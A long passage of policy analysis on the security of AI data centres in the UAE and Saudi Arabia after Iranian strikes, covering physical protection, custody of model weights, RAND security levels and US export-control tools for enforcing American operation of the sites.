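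On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards released a video with satellite imagery of the Stargate UAE site. The Next Web (2026) noted that Iran had not named the facility before. Iran threatened to strike if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

*Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. The Guards then claimed new missile strikes on Amazon's sites in Bahrain. A conflict monitor cited by ICT Business dates them to 18 and 21 July in Askar and 24 July in Zallaq. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed the 21 July claim when BTW Media covered it. Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg show damage in both towns, according to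 OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

The July strikes seem to have caused little new disruption because Amazon's Bahrain region was already down. On 30 April AWS had told customers there to rebuild from backups in other regions and warned that repairs would take several months. In mid-September one damaged facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

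### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Ordinary data-centre security, such as fences, guards and cameras, keeps out people on the ground but does little against drones. Cooling units and generators often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie, who had objected to the campus's location in 2025, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

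Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, according to the September Reuters report in The Straits Times, which drew on six unnamed people. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the UAE instead of the single campus announced in 2025. The first phase would continue at its present site with some protection against air attack. For the project as a whole, the sources described these measures:

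- Drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment
- Blast-resistant concrete
- Backup power and cooling systems
- Underground data centres
- Sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Three sources said the redesign included air defences, two described the mountain sites, and only one mentioned the concrete and the backup systems. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would probably have to be in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah.

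G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review", which does not rule out any of the changes the sources described. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. The UAE does not appear to have published a revised plan since.

The war had already made building in the Gulf more expensive. Just Security modelled a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Interceptors and tunnels would presumably widen the gap, and a developer might respond by spending less on guards or outside audits.

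Mohammed Soliman, the analyst who had asked for the chip licence terms to be made public, thinks commentators have exaggerated the damage to the Gulf's prospects. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), he called it "misguided" to declare the region's AI ambitions over. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (July 2026), he disputed the case for moving AI work out of the region.

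It is unclear whether OpenAI has committed to the campus. In September it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE, but people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it had still not signed a lease there. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026), OpenAI agreed on 2 November with G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company to deploy AI agents across the oil company's operations, but that agreement does not show that OpenAI has taken space at the campus. If the lease is still unsigned, OpenAI may still be able to negotiate who guards its servers and what happens to them in an evacuation.

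### Who guards the sites

No public source names the force that guards Stargate UAE. What is known about each layer of protection is uneven.

| Layer | Who is in charge | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | The UAE's armed forces | Any US role in defending the campus; who would run the new interceptors |
| Perimeter | Undisclosed, probably Emirati | The guards' employer, weapons and orders |
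| Building | G42 pays for it and its subsidiary Khazna develops it | Who will control the doors once it opens |
| Server hall | OpenAI and Oracle, according to the launch statement | Who may enter without an escort |

Air defence is the best-documented layer of physical protection. By 1 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones aimed at the country, and said it had intercepted most of them (Good Morning America, 2026). Drones still reached two data centres that day. The armed forces would most likely operate any interceptors at the campus too, since few governments let a company fire missiles.

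The perimeter guards could work for G42, a private contractor or the state. They are most likely under Emirati control because G42 is building the site on Emirati land. That would give the host government influence over who gets in, regardless of the contract terms on operators.

Inside the fence, G42 staff will probably look after the building while American companies look after the servers, as at Microsoft's sites. G42 controls both in its own data centres.

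Amazon uses guards, fences, video surveillance and alarms at its data centres, Chan reports. But it does not run every building that houses its equipment. For example, Bahrain's telecoms company Batelco operates the Askar facility, according to ICT Business. In Saudi Arabia, neither Humain nor its US partners have disclosed who will guard their sites.

### The campus and Al Dhafra Air Base

Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra, a base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts US troops. The campus's location was not publicly known before Iran's video. Iran has targeted the base during the war, and a missile that misses it, or debris from one that breaks up overhead, could hit the campus.

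The campus may also benefit from defences meant for the base. The extent of that benefit depends on where the launchers are, how far they reach and what their crews protect first when interceptors run short, none of which is public.

The campus is near US troops, but no published agreement obliges American forces to defend it, patrol its fence or enter its server halls. If guards abandoned the site, US soldiers would presumably need Emirati permission to secure it. The location also does not show that the campus will do military work.

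Some observers had expected American data centres to draw Washington further into the Gulf's defence. Just Security argues that the war has undercut that idea, because Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are now dealing with the consequences of a US-led conflict.

### Custody of weights during an attack

A strike on a data centre could let someone steal the copy of a model stored there while the usual controls are not working. This is a greater danger than the loss of the model, which is unlikely because the developer normally keeps copies elsewhere. Nobody has reported that the damaged Amazon sites held frontier weights or that a model was stolen from them, so the risks described here are inferred from the damage to the buildings.

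After the first UAE strike, the fire department cut the mains power and the generators, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes* reported that AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. A power cut erases the weights in the GPUs' memory but leaves the files on disk. Cameras, electronic locks and access logs may keep working on batteries for a while. Once they run out, the site depends on its guards until the power returns, and the operator may not control when that happens.

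Firefighters also have to go wherever the fire is, and nobody can vet them first. After the April strike in Bahrain, the interior ministry sent civil defence teams into a company's burning facility, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In those conditions, it is hard to enforce a rule that outsiders must be escorted in the server hall, particularly if the escorts have left.

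The Guards' warning to employees shows how that could happen without a strike. If American staff fly home and G42's technicians stay, a US company may remain the operator on paper while Emiratis look after its machines. A control that requires two people to open a rack also fails if one of them has left the country. Just Security expects the war to make skilled workers harder to attract and keep, so the operator might struggle to find vetted replacements.

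Repairs create a longer period of risk. AWS said its restoration work would include "a careful assessment of data health" and any necessary repairs to storage. A disk that no longer works in a server may still be readable in a laboratory, and a disk stolen from a burnt hall is easy to record as destroyed. Months of repairs also bring in contractors and replacement parts, which gives a foreign intelligence service, even one that had nothing to do with the attack, more chances to plant a person or a device.

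Encryption would reduce most of these risks if the keys were kept outside the region. With confidential computing, a server that has lost power must request its key again, and the model's owner could refuse until its own staff had inspected the hall. In an evacuation, the owner could destroy the local copy's key and send a new copy later. These measures would fail if the keys were in the same building, or if a local partner had its own working copy of the model. None of the companies has published an emergency plan for weights at a Gulf site.

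### What dispersal would do

Spreading the campus out would reduce the damage from any one strike, but the attacks on Amazon show the limits of that protection. AWS divides each cloud region into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. Its UAE region had three, and the March strikes disabled two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) says the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once. Iran would have to hit more targets if there were more sites, but CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* points out that drones are a fairly cheap way to keep up the pressure.

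Dispersal could increase the risk that weights are stolen. If each site storing a model had an independent 2% chance a year of losing a copy to a thief, the yearly risk of at least one theft across five sites would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The 2% is invented, and real sites would not be independent, since one stolen administrator account might open all of them. A single campus would also hold many copies, because every group of chips serving the model needs one, but five sites need five perimeters, five guard forces, five sets of repair contractors and secure links between them.

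A developer could avoid much of this by keeping its weights at one or two sites and using the rest for less sensitive work. The reported mountain sites would separate the most sensitive data in a similar way, but the Reuters report does not mention storing American companies' models there. A tunnel with few entrances would be easier to guard against both thieves and missiles, but its network connection would need the same limits as any other site's.

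## Whether frontier weights will be kept in the Gulf, and how well protected

OpenAI already runs recent models inside the UAE. Since August 2026 it has guaranteed some customers there that its models will process their content only on GPUs in the country, which requires those GPUs to hold the weights. Evidence about other developers' models is less direct. The controls that G42 and Microsoft have described are too general to place any Gulf site on RAND's five-level security scale with confidence.

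### OpenAI's models in the UAE

OpenAI calls this guarantee inference residency, as distinct from data residency, which covers only where it stores conversations and files. When OpenAI introduced data residency in the UAE in November 2025, inference residency was available only in the United States, VentureBeat reported. A Dubai bank could store its files in the UAE, but a model in another country might process them. The UAE is now one of three regions where OpenAI offers both, alongside the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. OpenAI offers neither in Saudi Arabia.

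Successive versions of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* show that the models available in the UAE have changed quickly. In August OpenAI listed only GPT-5.2, which was then about eight months old. The newer GPT-5.6 family was excluded, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. In the autumn OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 and one member of the newer family, GPT-5.6 Luna. The latest version lists the whole GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI has since released a later generation that it does not list for the UAE, so the country has recent OpenAI weights but apparently not the newest.

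OpenAI's page gives no reason for the delay. The company may be cautious about theft, but it may also have too few chips in the country or need time to test each model there.

The guarantee covers only eligible business, university and developer accounts, so an ordinary ChatGPT user in Abu Dhabi has no assurance about where the model runs. Even for eligible accounts, logins and request routing may take place abroad, so OpenAI could probably stop the service from outside the country. The page is for customers who worry about their own data and does not cover how OpenAI protects its weights.

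OpenAI does not name the data centres either. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reports that in November 2025 its UAE customers could store data in Microsoft's local data centres, and that OpenAI might later use its own infrastructure. Stargate UAE is an unlikely location, because its first 200 megawatts were still only expected on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The GPUs are more likely in Microsoft's or G42's existing buildings.

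The agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 support this. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, lists four:

- The Abu Dhabi government is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can apply. A first pilot, on food imports, already uses OpenAI models on GPUs in UAE data centres.
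- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, also on computers in the country.
- The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala will use them to analyse investments.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread its models through government, business and education.

The ADNOC agreement matters most for weight security. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reports that G42 will provide the computing infrastructure for the systems. As with Humain and xAI, the risk depends on whether G42 provides only the building or also administers the servers. The companies have not disclosed when the systems will start.

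### Microsoft's chips and the routing of requests

Microsoft's statement is older and less conclusive. In November 2025 the company wrote that it was using its GPUs in the UAE "to provide access to" models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. This most naturally means that the GPUs run those models, which would put the weights in the country, but the GPUs could instead handle small tasks, such as searching a company's documents, for applications that send difficult questions to a large model elsewhere. The statement also names no specific model, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's best weights were ever in the UAE.

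Microsoft's technical documentation shows that a model offered in a cloud region need not run there. In mid-2026 Microsoft offered customers of UAE North, one of its cloud regions, many OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. For ordinary pay-per-use customers these were "global" deployments, so a server in Sweden, or in any other Microsoft region with the model, could process a question typed in Dubai. The pay-per-use models that Microsoft promised to run inside UAE North were much smaller. Three converted text into numbers for searching, and one transcribed speech.

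Customers can also reserve capacity. On Microsoft's support forum, Ramakrishnan (2025) asked whether reserved capacity in UAE North kept all processing in the country, and an anonymous reply said that the system was designed to run the model there. That would put the weights of large models in the UAE, but a forum reply does not commit Microsoft to keeping them there. In its documentation for another product, Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 mini as available in Canada, with brackets to show that it runs in a different region. An availability table is therefore poor evidence of where weights are kept unless the provider also promises to process requests locally.

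### Latency, local data rules and money

Speed alone is a modest reason to keep weights in the Gulf, though the partners in Stargate UAE gave low-latency inference as one of the cluster's purposes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and northern Virginia is roughly 11,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live*, from Telnyx, a company that sells local inference, puts the actual added delay at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per request. That adds 2 to 4% to a 500-token answer, which takes ten seconds at 50 tokens a second. The delay matters more for live speech, or for an AI agent that makes a hundred requests in a row and would lose 20 to 40 seconds.

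Data rules are a stronger reason to keep weights in the Gulf. According to CSIS, UAE law generally requires companies to store and process health data inside the country unless the government authorises otherwise. Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf’s AI maturity test, according to OpenAI* reports that compliance staff at Gulf banks ask where a supplier processes data as well as where it stores it. A developer that keeps its weights abroad would lose some of these customers, however fast its connection.

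OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to make ChatGPT available across the UAE is much weaker evidence that frontier weights will be kept there. OpenAI described it as giving people "the ability to access OpenAI's technology", which it can do from servers in any country.

The data centres are mostly for inference, which means running models rather than training them. G42 executives told CSIS researchers in 2024 that they expected to build about 5 gigawatts in the UAE, mostly for inference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted GPUs for training because demand for inference was so high. The owners of an inference site could choose to run only open models, but they would earn less if their customers wanted the best closed ones.

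OpenAI also has a financial reason to please Gulf governments. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. OpenAI would find it awkward to tell Gulf investors that their countries were not safe enough for its newest model. It will probably keep placing newer weights in the UAE, although another round of attacks or a US order could stop it.

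### Four policies for a developer

A developer can serve its newest model from the Gulf, serve only older or smaller models there, keep all its weights in its home country, or train models in the Gulf. It can also combine these options, for example by routing ordinary users' requests outside the Gulf while serving banks from within it.

Serving the newest model locally is the best offer to customers whose data cannot leave the country, because they get the same product as Americans on the same day. It also makes the fullest use of an expensive site. But a thief who breaks in gets the company's most valuable file when it is worth most. The company must also send another set of weights abroad with every release and protect them on arrival. This policy makes sense only if the Gulf site is about as well defended as the company's best site at home.

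**Serving older or smaller models** limits the loss from theft. If the best open models have caught up with a closed model by the time it reaches Abu Dhabi, a thief gains little by stealing it. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models that were no more advanced than open ones for a similar reason. A G42 executive suggested to the CSIS researchers that the United States do something similar with chips, keeping each new generation to itself for a period such as six months before allowing exports.

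OpenAI's record in the UAE looks most like this policy, whether or not it chose the delay for security reasons. Its customers there have also had to do without some features, which currently include workspace agents and an improved form of memory. Some customers evidently accept this in return for local processing.

The protection is only partial. A developer may build its next model by training the old one further, so stolen weights could give a rival a head start. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack can still do so a year later, although defenders may have fixed some of the weaknesses such an attack would exploit. A small model is also quicker to copy.

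**Keeping weights at home and routing requests to them** is the safest choice against theft in the Gulf because no weights are stored there. The developer can still reach most consumers and many businesses, though its service depends on international cables. It loses hospitals, banks and ministries that require local processing, and these may turn to open models such as the Chinese Kimi K2.6, which Telnyx serves from Dubai. A US official who wants American models to spread in the region would count that as a loss.

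Routing does not stop a customer from sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train an imitation. This kind of copying is possible wherever the weights are kept. The developer has to detect it through its own monitoring, which is at least as easy to do from its home country.

**Training in the Gulf** offers the most computing power but carries the most risk, because the site would hold checkpoints and training code as well as finished weights. CSIS researchers reported that nearly all the leading US cloud and AI companies they spoke to would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States for very large data centres if export licences continued to arrive quickly. The companies' reasons included electricity and construction speed. xAI's plan to use a Saudi cluster for future Grok models comes closest to this policy.

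For most developers, combining the second and third policies currently looks like the best compromise. Developers would send older models to customers who need local processing and serve everyone else from data centers in their home country. The case for sending the newest model would be much stronger if a developer could show, with independent evidence, that the local site resists capable attackers.

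### The published controls and RAND's levels

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers each level should stop, so a list of security products can show only which levels are plausible. The table compares the main public claims about UAE sites with the kinds of measures RAND expects.

| Level | Public claims that fit it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs | Little, if G42's description is accurate |
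| SL2 | Guarded buildings, encryption, controls from the NIST catalogue | Whether every copy of the weights stays on protected servers |
| SL3 | Screening of staff and visitors, continuous monitoring | Tests against insiders, and of whether outside interfaces allow copying |
| SL4 | Chips that support confidential computing | Whether developers use it for their weights, who holds the keys, and any hardware limit on outgoing data |
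| SL5 | None | Isolated storage and eight independent layers of protection |

The claims are consistent with SL2 and include parts of SL3. Most concern G42's and Microsoft's sites in general, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether its models run in the same halls. A site's security might be better than its public description, since companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, or worse, since one shared administrator password can defeat many other controls.

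US officials worry most about the state-backed attackers at SL4, and the commercial standards that the CSIS researchers saw on their tour are not designed to stop them. The CSIS paper also cites a 2024 Semafor report that US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses China could exploit. These audits are closer to the right test than a list of controls, but the results are not public.

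An assessor who wanted to assign a level would need at least the following for each site that holds a copy:

- The employer of everyone who can enter the server hall or act as an administrator.
- Proof that confidential computing is switched on for the model in question, and the location of the key server.
- The highest rate at which data can leave the storage area, and whether hardware or software enforces it.
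- The results of simulated attacks, including one by a technician who works for the building's owner.
- A record of past incidents and how quickly staff noticed them.

The assessor would also have to examine the developer's offices and its sites in the United States. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so strong protection in Abu Dhabi does not help much if an engineer in California keeps another copy on a poorly secured machine.

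### Whether the location matters

Defenders of the Gulf deals can reply that American sites are not secure enough either, as the CSIS researchers acknowledged. If Chinese hackers can already steal a model from a data centre in Virginia, keeping it out of Abu Dhabi would do little to stop them. Much hacking takes place over the network, and a cloud company can use the same software and monitoring in both countries. A new building might also be better protected than an old American one. A G42 executive told the researchers that the company applied stricter controls than the US government or Microsoft required.

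This argument shows that a developer should not treat an American address as a security measure. It does not show that an extra copy is harmless. Suppose that thieves have an independent 2% chance each year of stealing a model from a Gulf site. The numbers are invented, but they show how the argument depends on security at home:

| Yearly chance of theft at home | Chance with the Gulf copy added | Increase |
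|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98% | 1.98 percentage points |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2 points |

Keeping a copy of the weights in the Gulf adds almost as much risk of theft when security in the US is mediocre as when it is good. The argument that weak US security makes this added risk negligible therefore holds only if theft in the US is nearly certain, which would be a larger problem for the developer than the Gulf copy.

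Keeping weights abroad also exposes them to the host government, which would have much less power over an American site. It controls the police, the courts and probably the guards outside. RAND's warning about intelligence services that use state power at home is relevant to the UAE. CSIS cites a 2025 Wired article describing years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists, activists and others by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled company. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and much of it reportedly became part of G42. This does not show that G42 would steal a customer's model, but developers should plan for threats from within the host country as well as from Chinese hackers.

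Theft would also be harder to investigate. If someone copied weights in Virginia, the FBI could seize computers and question staff, but in Abu Dhabi it would need Emirati cooperation, which might be slow if the suspect had official connections. The Iranian attacks add the dangers of evacuation, emergency repairs and a campus whose layout is still changing.

Location therefore matters little for attacks over the internet but a great deal for attacks that rely on physical access or state power. Confidential computing with the keys held in the United States would reduce the added risk in the Gulf but not remove it. A developer would need additional measures there to match the level of protection it accepts at home.

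## How a US-operator requirement could be enforced

An American company could lose control of a Gulf data centre gradually, as local staff take over its work, or suddenly, on the orders of the host government. The possible responses depend on who promised that Americans would run the site and what kind of document contains that promise.

| Arrangement | Promise about who runs the computers | Made by and to | Document | Published? | What follows a breach |
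|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings | Microsoft and G42 to each other; Microsoft to BIS | 2024 assurance agreement; export licences | No | Penalties and arbitration between the companies; action by BIS if the licence conditions still apply |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster | Commerce Department and the six partners to the public | Press release and launch statement; private contracts | Statements only | None stated |
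| G42's own chips | None known | G42 accepted security and reporting duties to BIS | November 2025 licence | No | Possible loss of approval; the licence duties have probably lapsed |
| Humain's own chips | None known | Humain accepted the same duties to BIS | November 2025 licence | No | BIS can revoke the licence or refuse more chips |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise that American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi campus is the most explicit of these and the hardest to enforce, because he made it in a press release, which gives nobody grounds to sue. OpenAI's and Oracle's contracts with G42 may let those companies sue, but the US government is not known to be a party to them. In October 2025 Chavez noted that Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft-G42 agreement, and warned that without clear legal terms, a host country's sovereignty over the buildings might override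 American influence.

### Refusing or revoking licences

BIS can act on an export licence within a day. BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* allows it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and to order a shipment in transit to turn back or unload at a port. BIS doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. It amended the section in 2011 to make clear that it could also stop licensed exports for foreign policy reasons, according to a copy of the notice in vLex's *Export Administration Regulations*.

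BIS's power to revoke licences is most useful against chips that have not yet arrived. The section provides no way to retrieve chips already in Riyadh, and revoking a licence cannot undo the copying of a weight file. BIS has the most leverage in Saudi Arabia, where Humain has approval for only a small part of the chips it wants. In the UAE, G42 and the main American companies no longer need licences, so BIS has little left to revoke.

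Chavez objects that officials use revocation after a serious problem has occurred. By then it is politically difficult and financially costly, so they may hesitate.

### Removing a recipient from the UAE list

The July 2026 rule has a 30-day procedure for adding a company to the approved-entity list but none for removing one, so BIS would have to amend the regulation. BIS could do that quickly, because such rules can take effect immediately. The July rule applied from 10 July, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS could also let G42's approval expire in April 2027.

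BIS would need to act before a handover. US export rules cover a change of user inside a country as well as shipments across a border, but the July rule exempts both if everyone receiving the chips is on the list. The list includes every UAE government agency and, for now, G42. If Abu Dhabi ordered Oracle to give its servers to the defence ministry, transferring the hardware would apparently need no licence, unless BIS changed the exemption in November 2026 or some other restriction applied. The same handover would be a violation if BIS had already removed the ministry from the list. Removing it afterwards would stop further chips but would not recover the servers or any copied weights.

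BIS would probably find it easier to remove G42 than to remove the Emirati government, which it praised as a military partner in the same rule.

### Forbidding a company to hand over a model

BIS can deal with weights directly by sending a developer an "is informed" letter. It sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 that gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has said that these letters follow a different process from licences, S&P Global reports.

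The June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A similar letter to OpenAI could bar it from giving a model to G42 in Abu Dhabi.

An export control on weights could also cover passwords and decryption keys. BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* requires authorisation to hand these over only if transferring the technology or software they protect would also require it, and the person handing them over knows that doing so would lead to an unauthorised release. No general rule now restricts the export of weights. An engineer who gave G42 the password to a model's storage might break no export rule today, but would probably break one if a letter had already placed that model under export control.

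The legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented for the department to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

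A letter that only forbade handing over weight files would avoid the dispute about remote use. But the June letter had two legal grounds, and one might be hard to use against an Emirati takeover. That ground was the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia, and BIS would need evidence of that risk. The other, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, might fit better.

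A letter binds the company that receives it. If G42 already had a copy, a letter to OpenAI would not make G42 delete it.

### Penalties and denial orders

Prosecutions take months or years, and in practice they threaten Americans much more than Gulf officials. Each violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The statute, published by govinfo, applies these penalties to people who act "willfully", so an engineer who gave up a password with armed police in the room could reasonably argue that he had no choice.

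BIS can also impose civil penalties without a criminal case. The maximum is $374,474 (as of January 2025, adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1 billion shipment of chips, the limit would be $2 billion. A company that surrendered model weights under orders could argue that the $374,474 maximum applied because the weights had no sale price, even if the model had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. BIS could penalize the handover only if a rule prohibited it.

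A temporary denial order works much faster because BIS can issue it without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. It is one of four measures in eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*. An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. The company named in the order usually loses all its export privileges, and nobody else may take part with it in an export that falls under US rules.

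An order against G42 would stop NVIDIA from selling it chips, but would not remove a copy of a model already on G42's servers. It would also disrupt American companies that have equipment in G42's buildings, so Washington would be reluctant to issue one.

### Suing under a contract

Only the parties to a contract can claim under it. Microsoft can take G42 to arbitration in London, and OpenAI and Oracle may have similar undisclosed rights. A large arbitration usually takes more than a year. The tribunal could award damages and perhaps order G42 to delete a file, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

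G42 might also argue that an order from its own government excused the breach. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that force majeure clauses, which release a party from its duties after events outside its control, sometimes cover government action. The firm was advising American customers who might suddenly lose access to a model, but a Gulf landlord could use the same kind of clause. Microsoft could reply that the order was not really outside G42's control, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. A well-drafted contract would settle this in advance by making G42 pay for any takeover by the state.

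### Withholding chips, updates and new models

Suppliers can stop supporting a site without a court order. BIS can force them to stop through a denial order or a new licence requirement.

Withholding new chips would take months to have much effect, because the existing ones would keep working. Existing chips would also keep working without software updates, but engineers would gradually have more trouble fixing security flaws and running newer models. Withholding new models is quickest, since a developer can decide not to send the next one. OpenAI already appears to keep its latest generation of models out of the UAE.

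None of these measures would eliminate a stolen copy of a model's weights. Withholding newer models would let the copy's commercial value fall as better models came out elsewhere, but it would remain as dangerous in the wrong hands as when it was stolen.

### Emirati and Saudi law on compelled access

Emirati law does not expressly require cloud providers to disclose the data they host, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data disclosure requirements*. In practice, the police have broad rights to demand data in criminal investigations, and the security agencies have even broader rights when they see a risk to national security. *Data disclosure requirements* covers Dubai's financial free zone, so the details may differ at a campus in Abu Dhabi. It adds that some banks have written procedures for informal requests from law enforcement. A company that runs AI models would need something similar,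 because a phone call from an official may never be followed by a written order that the company could challenge.

Saudi Arabia's cloud rules forbid providers from giving customers' content to third parties, with exceptions that include disclosure required by Saudi law (Al Tamimi's *CITC's New Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework in Saudi Arabia*). If xAI rented servers from Humain, Grok's weights would probably count as a customer's content, and the Saudi authorities could demand them from Humain. If xAI ran its own servers, the authorities would have to approach xAI or enter the site.

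An earlier draft of Saudi cybersecurity controls went further, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia’s Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*. It banned providers from obeying foreign laws that conflict with their Saudi duties on cybersecurity and data. A provider would also have to tell the Saudi authorities promptly if it received a conflicting foreign order that might lead to disclosure of data held in the kingdom. It is unclear whether the final controls kept these rules. If they did, Saudi law could bar Amazon from complying with a US demand for information about a Saudi site.

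Existing statutes may matter less in the UAE and Saudi Arabia than they would in Europe. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that both governments can "override legislation overnight" to achieve their national interests.

### An order to hand over access or leave

Suppose Abu Dhabi ordered OpenAI and Oracle to either give G42 administrator access to Stargate UAE or leave the country. There is no public evidence that it plans to. The table assumes that the cluster is running and holds OpenAI's weights.

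| Time | OpenAI and Oracle | BIS | UAE government |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Refuse or play for time, stop the service, withhold keys, delete the weights, move staff out | Send a letter forbidding the handover; issue a denial order against G42 | Close the site to American staff and put its own guards on the doors |
| First month | Begin arbitration, serve customers from elsewhere, send no new models | Take G42 off the approved list and stop further chips | Pass a law or obtain a court order to support the takeover, freeze payments, offer a settlement |
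| First year | Pursue damages; write off the site or return on new terms | Open penalty cases; refuse applications or restore approval in a settlement | Run open models on the chips, look for Chinese suppliers, or give control back |

The first day matters most for the weights, because every later measure depends on whether the government has obtained them. The companies could withhold the decryption keys if they had kept them in the United States, but if the weights were stored unencrypted on ordinary disks, anyone who gained administrator access would have the model.

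The US companies' departure would be acceptable for weight security if they had deleted the model weights first. But hospitals and ministries would lose their service, and the UAE would gain a building full of advanced chips.

Executives in California can refuse an order from Abu Dhabi at little personal risk, but their engineers on site cannot. A letter from BIS would give the companies a legal reason to refuse, but it would not protect those engineers from the local police. Everyone would be safer if staff in the country had no power to release keys or export weights. They could then truthfully tell an official that the decision was not theirs.

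BIS's position on the first day is weaker than it may appear from the table. A denial order requires an imminent violation, and handing servers to G42 or an Emirati agency may not count as a violation under the July rule. BIS would probably have to send its letter first and base any further action on it. Officials could send the letter within hours if they had already drafted it. Otherwise, they would still be working out their legal powers while the guards were being replaced.

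If the same dispute arose in Saudi Arabia at a site that Humain owns and runs, there would be no American operator to expel. The government could tell Humain to open a tenant's files, and the tenant might never find out. But chips there still need a licence, so BIS could revoke Humain's approval the same day without rewriting a list.

### How much the Gulf states would lose

A takeover would do Abu Dhabi considerable harm because G42 cannot fill the campus without American chips, and this is much of the case for trusting the arrangement. In 2025, Just Security expected China to make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably fewer than Chinese buyers alone wanted. Huawei may make more now, but replacing NVIDIA across a 5-gigawatt campus would still be very hard. Egan told The Cipher Brief that computing power is "physical and sticky infrastructure" that countries are less likely to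 abandon for another supplier.

The UAE also hosts US troops and wants American support against Iran. It would struggle to replace engineers who left. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. A ruler who wanted the country to become a centre for AI would have to be desperate to risk all this for one model that would soon be out of date.

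This is a good argument against expecting an open seizure in the next few years, but it weakens as the sites grow. If the UAE had 500,000 advanced chips and could import another 500,000 a year, a one-year ban would leave it with half the chips it would otherwise have had. If it already had 2.5 million, the same ban would reduce its total by only a sixth. The ban would still do harm, because older chips lose value as new generations appear, but the UAE would have far more computing power to use during a dispute.

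A 2025 Just Security article, published soon after the deals, anticipated this shift. It suggested that if the Gulf states came to see AI as too important to leave to others, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese companies or even try to seize the chips. Letting G42 own a whole cluster while US companies rented their portion would be particularly dangerous, according to the article, because a single national project might then take over all the chips on the site.

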